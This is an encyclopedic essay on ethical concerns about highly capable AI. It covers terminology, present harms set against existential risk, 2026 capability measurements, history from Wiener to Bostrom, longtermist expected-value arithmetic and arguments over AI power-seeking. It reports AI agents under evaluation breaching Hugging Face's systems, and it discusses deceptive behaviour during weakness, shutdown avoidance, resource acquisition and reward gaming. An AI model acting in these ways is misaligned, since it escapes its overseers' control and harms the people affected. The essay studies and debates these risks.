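# Ethical concerns about highly capable AI, and how public debate sets them apart from present harms

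## The ethical concerns about highly capable AI and the words used for them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that has long required a human mind, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. People object on moral grounds both to harm that AI does now, as when a screening program turns down loan applicants because of the district they live in, and to harm that far more capable systems might do later, including the death of everyone on Earth. Public debate often treats these two concerns as rival causes. Each has its own experts and vocabulary, and people on either side complain that the other gets too much attention. How far the causes compete is partly a question of fact, and much of the confusion about it comes from the words people use.

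### The terms

*Highly capable AI* is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across many kinds of intellectual work. Such a system could draft a contract, fix a payroll program and plan a laboratory experiment, each about as well as a professional. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every human is neither, because it can only play chess.

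*Present harms* are harms that AI systems are already doing to identifiable people or institutions. Examples include a stranger putting a woman's face into a pornographic video and a firm losing money because a scammer used a cloned voice to order a clerk to wire it. *Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave a similar definition in *Astronomical Waste*. Because the definition includes the loss of humanity's prospects, a world government that nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died while it took power.

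*Accumulative risk* is existential risk that builds up through many smaller harms rather than through the single decisive event people usually picture. For example, fraud, fake news and unemployment might weaken a society's institutions until they collapse in a war or an epidemic that the society would once have survived.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good. If a company tells a system to reduce the number of customer complaints and the system hides the complaint form, the system is misaligned even though the number falls. What makers or users intend can also differ from what is good. A system that carries out a dictator's orders does what its user intends, but few people would call the result good.

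*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Expert bodies define it differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped to produce, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), from a 40-member panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, uses the term more broadly, for situations in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An agent that ignored its operators for an afternoon before someone shut it down might well meet the panel's definition but would not meet the stricter one. The computer scientist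 Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second, so the difference is hardly a split between rival camps.

The *distraction argument* is the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or political will from present harms. For example, a summit devoted entirely to extinction may leave a minister no time for rules on hiring software. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist with a fortune to give away might fund research on engineered pandemics instead of malaria nets, reasoning that extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. The *precautionary principle* is the rule that a possible grave harm can justify restraint before anyone has proved it. A government follows this rule if it bans a food additive on early signs of toxicity, or halts the training of larger AI systems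 until their makers can show they are safe.

*Accelerationism* is the view that developers should build AI as fast as possible because delay leads to deaths and lost welfare. Accelerationists argue that during any pause, patients will die of diseases that better AI might have cured. Critics use the word more loosely. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who finds accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances, applies the term to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). But under many sets of assumptions, Bostrom recommends a brief pause just before full deployment.

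### The range of concerns

Nine concerns come up repeatedly. For most of them, the evidence on the present comes from Bengio and colleagues, who drew on research published before December 2025, so their figures are a year or more behind the systems now in use. The figure on computing power comes from the UN panel, as reported in The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026).

| Concern | Its form today | Its form with much more capable systems |
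|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | In summer 2026 AI agents under evaluation at the developer OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed the case in September | People can no longer correct or stop systems that act against their interests; at worst, extinction |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Criminal groups and state-associated attackers use AI in their operations; Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | Expert help that lets a small group make a biological weapon; automated attacks on power or water supplies |
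| Concentration of power | Two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems, according to The Next Web | A state or company that controls the best systems can watch and coerce everyone else, perhaps for good |
| Loss of work | Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing | AI does most intellectual work more cheaply than people can, and wages and employment fall widely |
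| Unfair treatment | Systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data, as Bengio and colleagues report | The same few systems decide on jobs, loans and benefits everywhere, and fix today's prejudices in place |
| Deception and manipulation | Criminals use AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented; Bengio and colleagues call such harms well documented | Systems out-argue almost anyone, or hide what they are doing from the people who oversee them |
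| Dependence and loss of human skill | Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report more loneliness and less social engagement among a small share of them | People hand over decisions that they can no longer check, and lose the skill to take them back |
| Environmental cost | Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, by the account of Bengio and colleagues | Much more computing, and with it more demand for electricity, water and minerals, unless AI finds cleaner methods |
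| Moral status of AI systems | No documented harm; nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a system can feel anything | Companies run vast numbers of systems that can suffer, and neglect their welfare |

Eight of the nine rows have an entry in both columns, which suggests that present harms and future dangers overlap. A lawyer who works on voice-cloning fraud and a researcher who fears systems that deceive their overseers are to some extent dealing with the same concern. The overlap shouldn't be overstated, though, because an entry in the middle column may rest on limited evidence. For work, the best evidence to the end of 2025 showed only fewer openings for young people in a few occupations. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think widespread automation could substantially reduce employment and wages.

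The entries also measure different things. A count of computing power shows who could dominate the technology, but not whether anyone has abused that position, though Bengio, in remarks published by ITU, the UN agency for digital technology, thinks that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests already largely dictate the speed and direction of AI development. The environmental figure is a sum of money, which is at best a rough guide to electricity use and emissions. There are many documented cases of scams and fake images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

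Moral status appears only in the right-hand column. If a system could suffer, then deleting it, or running a million copies of it on dull work, would raise a moral question regardless of the effect on people. Someone who doubts that AI systems could suffer would leave both cells of that row empty, while someone who suspects that today's systems already feel something would fill both.

Other concerns fall on only one side of the division between present harms and highly capable AI. Biological weapons are a concern about highly capable AI. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The worry deserves some weight because it came from people who had tested the models, but it is not evidence that an attack has taken place. Sexual fakes are a present harm, since they injure the person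 shown whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. Poor performance in rarer languages is also a present harm, and it may shrink as systems improve.

Loss of control moved towards the middle column during 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues still wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks. By September, Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN panel, said that the three conditions researchers had warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in charge.

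Experts also divide the field among themselves. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition omits these topics to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It is intended to complement the broader work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains, including the economy, security and the environment, human rights, and child safety. This division of labour is sensible, but a minister who reads only the 2026 safety report will learn a lot about cyberattacks and almost nothing about discrimination. The "emerging risks" in that report include harms that are already happening, such as fraud and blackmail.

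### "Near-term" and "long-term"

People commonly call present harms "near-term" and the dangers of much more capable systems "long-term". This is understandable, because the evidence for the two differs. Researchers can interview scam victims and count the money lost, but to study future systems they have to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge for the risks that may arise from later advances. However, the labels describe this difference in evidence as a difference in timing, and the timing they imply may be wrong.

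Advanced AI may arrive soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress much. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best and have no AI. Before METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published new evidence in November, the most bullish of them had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. They admit that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. But even if their forecast is a decade too early, the "long term" would begin while most of today's workers are still working.

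A present harm may last for generations, which would make "near-term" an odd name for it. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10% at the end of 2025. If AI raises incomes where people use it, children born this year in places where few people do will inherit the gap, and their own children may too.

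The two labels combine four distinctions that researchers later separated. They also make long-term problems sound as if they can wait. The UN panel, by contrast, argues that policymakers need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma" and add that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work.

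### How capable AI is in December 2026

The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time, so a model with a one-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase if sustained for a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

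Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relation is close to a straight line, so the correction mostly affects estimates of early progress and changes the recent gains little.

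A more serious problem is that the tasks leave out much valuable work. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but much valuable work does not fit that description. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, although the newest models had gone within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap at OpenAI widened between June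 and October.

A factor of 33 should worry anyone who uses a benchmark curve to predict dates, but it does not mean that highly capable AI is far off. Highly capable AI, as defined above, is already partly here. In software, and in other work whose results a computer can check, the best systems perform at the level of skilled people, though in open-ended research they mostly do not.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. Anthropic, a leading developer, gave METR unusual access to its internal evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues based their move to 2027 on this estimate.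 Outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also concedes that much of that evidence can be interpreted in several ways.

Anthropic wrote, in the filing for its sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company sets that threshold at double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI's work as a plausible cause of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

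### Expected value, and whose lives count

The standard tool for weighing a small chance of an enormous disaster against a certain but limited harm is *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a foundation can fund either clinics that will certainly save 1,000 lives or safety research that has one chance in 1,000 of preventing a disaster that would kill 5 million people. The expected value of the research is 0.001 × 5,000,000 = 5,000 lives, five times that of the clinics, although in 999 cases out of 1,000 it saves nobody.

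If the chance is instead one in 10,000, the expected value of the research drops to 500 lives and the clinics become the better choice. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size is enough to reverse the ranking here. This is one reason people who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about the conclusion. Others reject the arithmetic because they do not think a one-in-a-thousand gamble can take priority over people who could certainly be saved.

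Anyone who calculates an expected value must also decide whose lives to include. The *person-affecting view* judges an act by what it does for particular people, in this case those alive today. The *impersonal view* counts good lives no matter who lives them, including people who may never exist. Bostrom notes in the 2026 paper that individual mortality is a major concern from the person-affecting perspective, while existential risk is a central one from the impersonal perspective.

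The two views can lead to different conclusions about delay. In a hypothetical case, 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left to live. If developers build superintelligence now, there is a 10% risk that it kills everyone immediately; otherwise, medical advances let each person live another 100 years. If they wait 50 years, the risk falls to 5%, but nearly everyone alive today will have died by then. Building now gives a person alive today 0.9 × 100 = 90 expected years, compared with 40 for waiting, so the person-affecting view favours building now.

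The calculation can also include future people. Suppose a trillion of them will live for 80 years each if humanity survives, and waiting raises the chance of survival by five percentage points. Waiting then adds an expected 50 billion lives, or 4 trillion years of life. It also takes 50 expected years from each person alive today, or 400 billion years in total. On the impersonal view, waiting is better because the gain is ten times the loss. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement can arise without extreme ones.

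The case for building now depends on the promise of longer life. If everyone has 40 years left whether or not superintelligence arrives, building now is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 years against 40 for waiting, and both views favour delay. Bostrom recognised the importance of this assumption in 2003. If nobody now alive will live to benefit from advanced technology, then on the person-affecting view extinction is a very large disaster, comparable to world poverty or disease, and reducing the risk of it is one important cause among several. If some people will, speed begins to matter, and a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the danger of dying of old age against the danger of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A utilitarian who takes the impersonal view does not face this trade-off, because galaxies last for billions of years and any realistic delay lasts for decades at most. Bostrom estimated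 that, on this view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

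## Early warnings and the moral weight of the far future, 1960 to 2014

Both kinds of worry about AI are decades old. In the nineteenth century, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines might take control of mankind. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected the same of thinking machines, which he said would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

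### Wiener, Good and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a fuller account of how people could lose control of a machine they had built. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the common and reassuring belief that a machine can only produce what people put into it. He gave the example of draughts programs that reviewed their past games and changed the weight they gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of training, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

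Wiener thought the danger came from learning combined with speed. A machine that learns may act for reasons its operators don't understand, and it may finish the job before they can work those reasons out. An off switch therefore protects them less than it seems to, because they may not know when to press it. Wiener compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over for lack of feedback about where the limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

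Wiener also gave a graver example. Military planners can't train a machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the scoring of the game differs from the country's real goals, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. Wiener wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". This is the problem of alignment, and in his version it doesn't require superintelligence, since the bottle factory could have gone wrong with the equipment of 1960. He didn't expect greater intelligence to make machines more obedient either, because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He also had a more immediate economic worry, and in *The Human Use of Human Beings* he predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour.

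I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, was more hopeful. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would all happen in 1978. He also forecast unemployment and overpopulation, and recommended that there eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, to prevent conflict between rival machines.

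In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often omit this condition. For example, organism.earth's page of excerpts, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, stops just before it.

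The weak step is the explosion, which Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. The definition guarantees that the machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, and they never total more than 20. If each redesign adds more than the last, there is no such ceiling. Only evidence from research can show which pattern holds. That is why METR's recent estimate of how much AI has sped up work at Anthropic matters so much to forecasters. Good was wrong that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. But he also expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading systems are neural networks.

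Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a more immediate concern about how people responded to ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) explains that ELIZA scanned each typed sentence for keywords, ranked them, and turned the user's own words into a question. Someone who complained about "everybody" might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". The program understood nothing, and Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

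In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers have no wisdom, so people ought not to give them tasks that demand it. This conclusion does not depend on how capable machines become. In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum conceded that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes get them right, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

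John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", read the book as claiming that computers can never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied making this claim and said he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that patients of a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects. I think most readers would say McCarthy made the stronger argument, because Weizenbaum had no evidence about how patients would come to see themselves.

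Weizenbaum's argument about responsibility is stronger. In a 1972 article that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum warned that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis on which to challenge it. A loan applicant rejected by a screening program has the same complaint today. Weizenbaum also expected large organisations to use speech recognition for snooping, and cited a 1975 newspaper report that the US National Security Agency was already using computers to sort intercepted cables. These harms were already happening or close to happening. So by 1976 prominent researchers had published both kinds of warning, and Wiener and Good had each voiced both without treating them as competing concerns.

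### The price of delay

None of the three tried to calculate how bad a permanent loss of humanity's future would be. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) offers a way to do so, although it starts with what is lost through delay. Most of the stars' energy goes to waste, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support people with worthwhile lives. Every year of delay in settling space therefore means that some people who could have lived never will.

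Bostrom gives two estimates of that loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It contains roughly 10 trillion (10¹³) stars. If each could support 10 billion (10¹⁰) people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Dividing that by the roughly 3 billion seconds in a century, about the length of a life, gives a loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. The other estimate allows for simulated people. If a computer built around a star performs 10⁴² operations a second and simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷, each star could run 10²⁵ minds. The loss then comes to about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

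These figures look like an overwhelming case for haste. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because an extinct humanity settles nothing at all. A short calculation reproduces the paper's figure of more than 10 million years of delay for one percentage point of risk. Suppose that a settled future would last *T* years, that each year is equally valuable, and that humanity reaches it with probability *P*. Its expected value is *P* × *T*. A safer path raises the probability by *d* but costs *D* years, so its value is (*P* + *d*) × (*T* − *D*). The two paths are equally good when

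*D* = *d* × *T* / (*P* + *d*).

If the future lasts a billion years and the rise is from 99% to 100%, *D* is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years. If the rise is from 49% to 50%, *D* is 20 million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so 10 million years is a low estimate.

By the same formula, bringing the settlement of space forward by a year would add about 300 million trillion lives on the lower estimate, but an added extinction risk of one in a billion would cancel that gain. Someone who accepts the premises should therefore turn down almost any acceleration that carries a measurable danger. Bostrom sums up the utilitarian's task as "Minimize existential risk!" He thinks many non-utilitarians should agree, provided that they add up the value of lives and do not count later ones for much less.

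The trade-off depends on the value of *T*. If other dangers mean that civilisation can expect to last another 10,000 years rather than a billion, a percentage point of risk reduction is worth about a century of delay. Discounting weakens the trade-off further. Bostrom says that the loss from waste would still be enormous with some discounting of future goods, which may be true at very low rates. But if a life counts for 1% less with each year that it lies in the future, the whole future is worth only about 100 years at today's value, and a percentage point is worth only one year of delay. Anyone who discounts at an ordinary rate therefore has little reason to give the far future much weight. Most utilitarians reject such discounting because they think a person's happiness matters equally whenever it occurs.

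Writers who cite Bostrom now generally use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss if humanity never settles space. The paper of that title originally used the phrase for the loss from settling space late. The newer meaning fits the paper's conclusion better than it fits the first pages.

### From the far future to AI and longtermism

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2003, Bostrom applied this reasoning to superintelligence. His well-known example is a machine whose makers give it the goal of producing paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He still advised building superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. He reasoned that humanity would probably have to take that gamble eventually, and that a well-designed superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with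 advanced nanotechnology. Minimising existential risk can therefore mean developing a technology quickly if it would lower other risks.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined Good's intelligence explosion with Wiener's concern about giving a machine the wrong purpose. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not share human values. He used the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that systems with very different final goals would find the same intermediate aims useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. While a system was weak, it might behave well to avoid being corrected, then act against its makers once they could no longer stop it. If its abilities had grown fast enough, nobody else would be strong enough to resist it.

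The book brought these ideas to a wide audience. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described Bostrom as arguably the leading philosopher of transhumanism, a movement that expects accelerating technology to transform society and human biology. Critics later cited his transhumanism to argue that longtermism is the ideology of the technology industry.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers at Oxford, generalised the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Under strong longtermism, the far future is the most important consideration in today's most important decisions, whether these concern AI, asteroids or epidemics. In one illustration, they suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, so a $100 gift would lower it by one in a trillion. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, that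 gift would save a trillion lives in expectation, and even with 10¹⁴ it would save 100. The same $100 spent on malaria nets, at about $4,000 per life, would save a fortieth of a life.

### Objections to counting the far future

Many people distrust such numbers, because any prize, however unlikely, can outweigh a certain good if it is large enough. Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger persuades a philosopher to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. However little the philosopher believes the promise, the mugger can raise the reward until the expected value favours paying.

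Some longtermists reply that ignoring small probabilities has problems too. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, consider a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to win than the one before but with a far larger prize. Someone who accepts every exchange ends up with a tiny chance of a vast prize, but anyone who refuses must at some point turn down a larger prize, however large, to avoid a slight drop in probability, which also seems unreasonable. Other longtermists deny that the probabilities are tiny. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, the donor of $100 has one chance in a trillion of making the difference, but a government that spends $1 billion has one in 100,000, and governments routinely spend money on flood defences and reactor safety to avert disasters about as unlikely. The second reply seems to me more useful in politics,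 though it works only if somebody can defend the estimate of one in 100,000.

Another worry is that nobody can know the overall consequences of an act, as James Lenman argued in 2000. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose descendants will include Adolf Hitler. Most acts have distant effects of this kind, good or bad, which may far outweigh the effects anyone can foresee. Longtermists answer that extinction is an exception because it is permanent, so preventing it has at least one predictable effect on the distant future.

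Agreeing that preventing extinction matters does not establish which acts would prevent it. I. J. Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". By 1998, as James Barrat recounts in *Our Final Invention*, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Human survival was still at stake, but the recommended action had reversed. Alignment research raises a similar doubt, since a method that makes systems more obedient also makes them easier to sell, and may bring more dangerous ones sooner. Wiener thought that individual scientists could see only a small part of where their work was leading, and took this as a reason not to assume that faster is better.

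Some philosophers reject the premise that possible people count. Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. On this view, the ten trillion lives a second are no loss, because nobody exists to be deprived of them. The view is awkward when a policy affects who is born. If a government buries toxic waste carelessly, the change in policy alters who meets whom, and the people it poisons two centuries later would otherwise never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has no victims on a strict person-affecting view. Bostrom acknowledges that on this view, effects on which people will exist generally give no moral reasons for action.

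The person-affecting view also leads to enormous numbers. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to assign less than, say, a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy a settled universe. If they could live for a billion subjective years, a 1% chance of doing so would be worth 10 million expected years, compared with the roughly 40 years that sudden extinction would otherwise take from them. He concedes that it is not obvious how much anyone would gain from such a life, since extra wealth adds little to well-being once basic needs are met. The 2026 paper on timing returns to the possibility of very long lives.

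### Would AI seek power?

Someone who accepts all the arithmetic still needs a reason to think that AI in particular threatens humanity's survival. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known case in six premises, and in 2021 gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The premises are that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI systems that act on their own plans (65%); that people will have strong incentives to do so (80%); that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%); that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways (65%); that this will grow until humanity has lost all power (40%); and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplied together, the probabilities come to about 5%, an estimate that Carlsmith later raised to more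 than 10%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, contends that the leading arguments for the third and fourth premises fail because they conflate three claims. The first, which few people dispute, is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power. The argument needs a third, stronger claim, that they would pursue it to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI system might likewise value power but not pursue it at the expense of other things it values.

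People who believe in the danger cite cases in which training instilled the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts these cases but notes that the systems were very simple. Language models are much better at interpreting what people want. Thorstad told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

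That test is weak evidence because a model's answer to a moral question may not match what it does when it has a task to finish. Bostrom had already argued in *Superintelligence* that a system could understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else. In the same summer as Thorstad's paper, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, although models of that generation can readily explain why breaking in is wrong. The incident suggests that understanding morality is not enough to make a system act morally. However, Thorstad disputes a claim about AI seeking permanent control of humanity, and the break-in fell far short of that.

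Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to establish the tendency to seek power mathematically. They defined the power an agent has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V** is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which they subtract because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over the rewards the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

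In one example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down for good. If shutting down brings a reward of 3 and no state in either room brings more than 2, the agent shuts itself down. But if the rewards are shuffled at random, the 3 will usually land in one of the rooms, because they contain more states, and the agent will then stay switched on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that the state with more options gives more power in at least half of the possible rearrangements of the rewards. They conjectured that capable agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

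Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and that the theorem also applies to an agent whose goal is to save the whales. The counting also proves too much. If engineers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, and where it could only count sheep, the same theorem would imply that most agents tend to go there. And we can learn little about the goals a system will have after training by counting rearrangements. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but it isn't luck that a decent person wants to help. This last point seems right to me as a criticism of the theorem. It shifts the dispute to whether training reliably produces decent systems, which the theorem does not address.

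Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the danger, and that such doubts make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. A longtermist can accept the criticism and still resist the conclusion. If the criticism led someone to divide Carlsmith's original 5% by 100, the remaining risk would be one in 2,000. Assuming a billion-year future, eliminating that risk would still be worth a delay of about 500,000 years. Only a far smaller probability would change the ranking, and at that point the longtermist is relying on the kind of reasoning that led Bostrom's philosopher to hand over his wallet for a tiny chance of a vast reward.

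## Two camps form and researchers try to reconcile them, 2015 to 2021

By the end of 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had taken up the warning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Both said publicly that superhuman AI could bring enormous benefits but might end the human race if people deployed it carelessly. Over the next few years, journalists and academics published findings of harm from software that courts and companies were already using. By 2016, people were describing the two concerns as rivals.

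### The 2015 open letter

In January 2015, many AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute works to reduce existential risk, and Hawking and Musk sat on its scientific advisory board. The letter is mild. It calls for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and it never mentions extinction or superintelligence.

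The MIT physicist Max Tegmark circulated an open letter on robust AI research to find common ground between people like Bostrom and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought that one-sided coverage of the dangers was giving the field a bad name. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Over 11,000 people eventually signed, including both Bostrom and Etzioni.

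It came with a longer document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published under the same title. The document begins with short-term priorities, the first of which is to forecast which jobs AI will automate and when. It warns that the resulting inequality may fall along lines of race, class and gender. It also covers privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability. For instance, the makers of self-driving cars might face 20,000 lawsuits even if their cars halved the roughly 40,000 traffic deaths a year in the United States.

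The long-term priorities concern systems that surpass people in most cognitive tasks, but much of the work is the same. Engineers have to check that a system meets its specification, that the specification is what they actually want, and that they can still correct the system once it is running. In one of the document's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner asked to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. The mistake is the same as in Wiener's bottle factory, and it could also occur in a far more capable machine.

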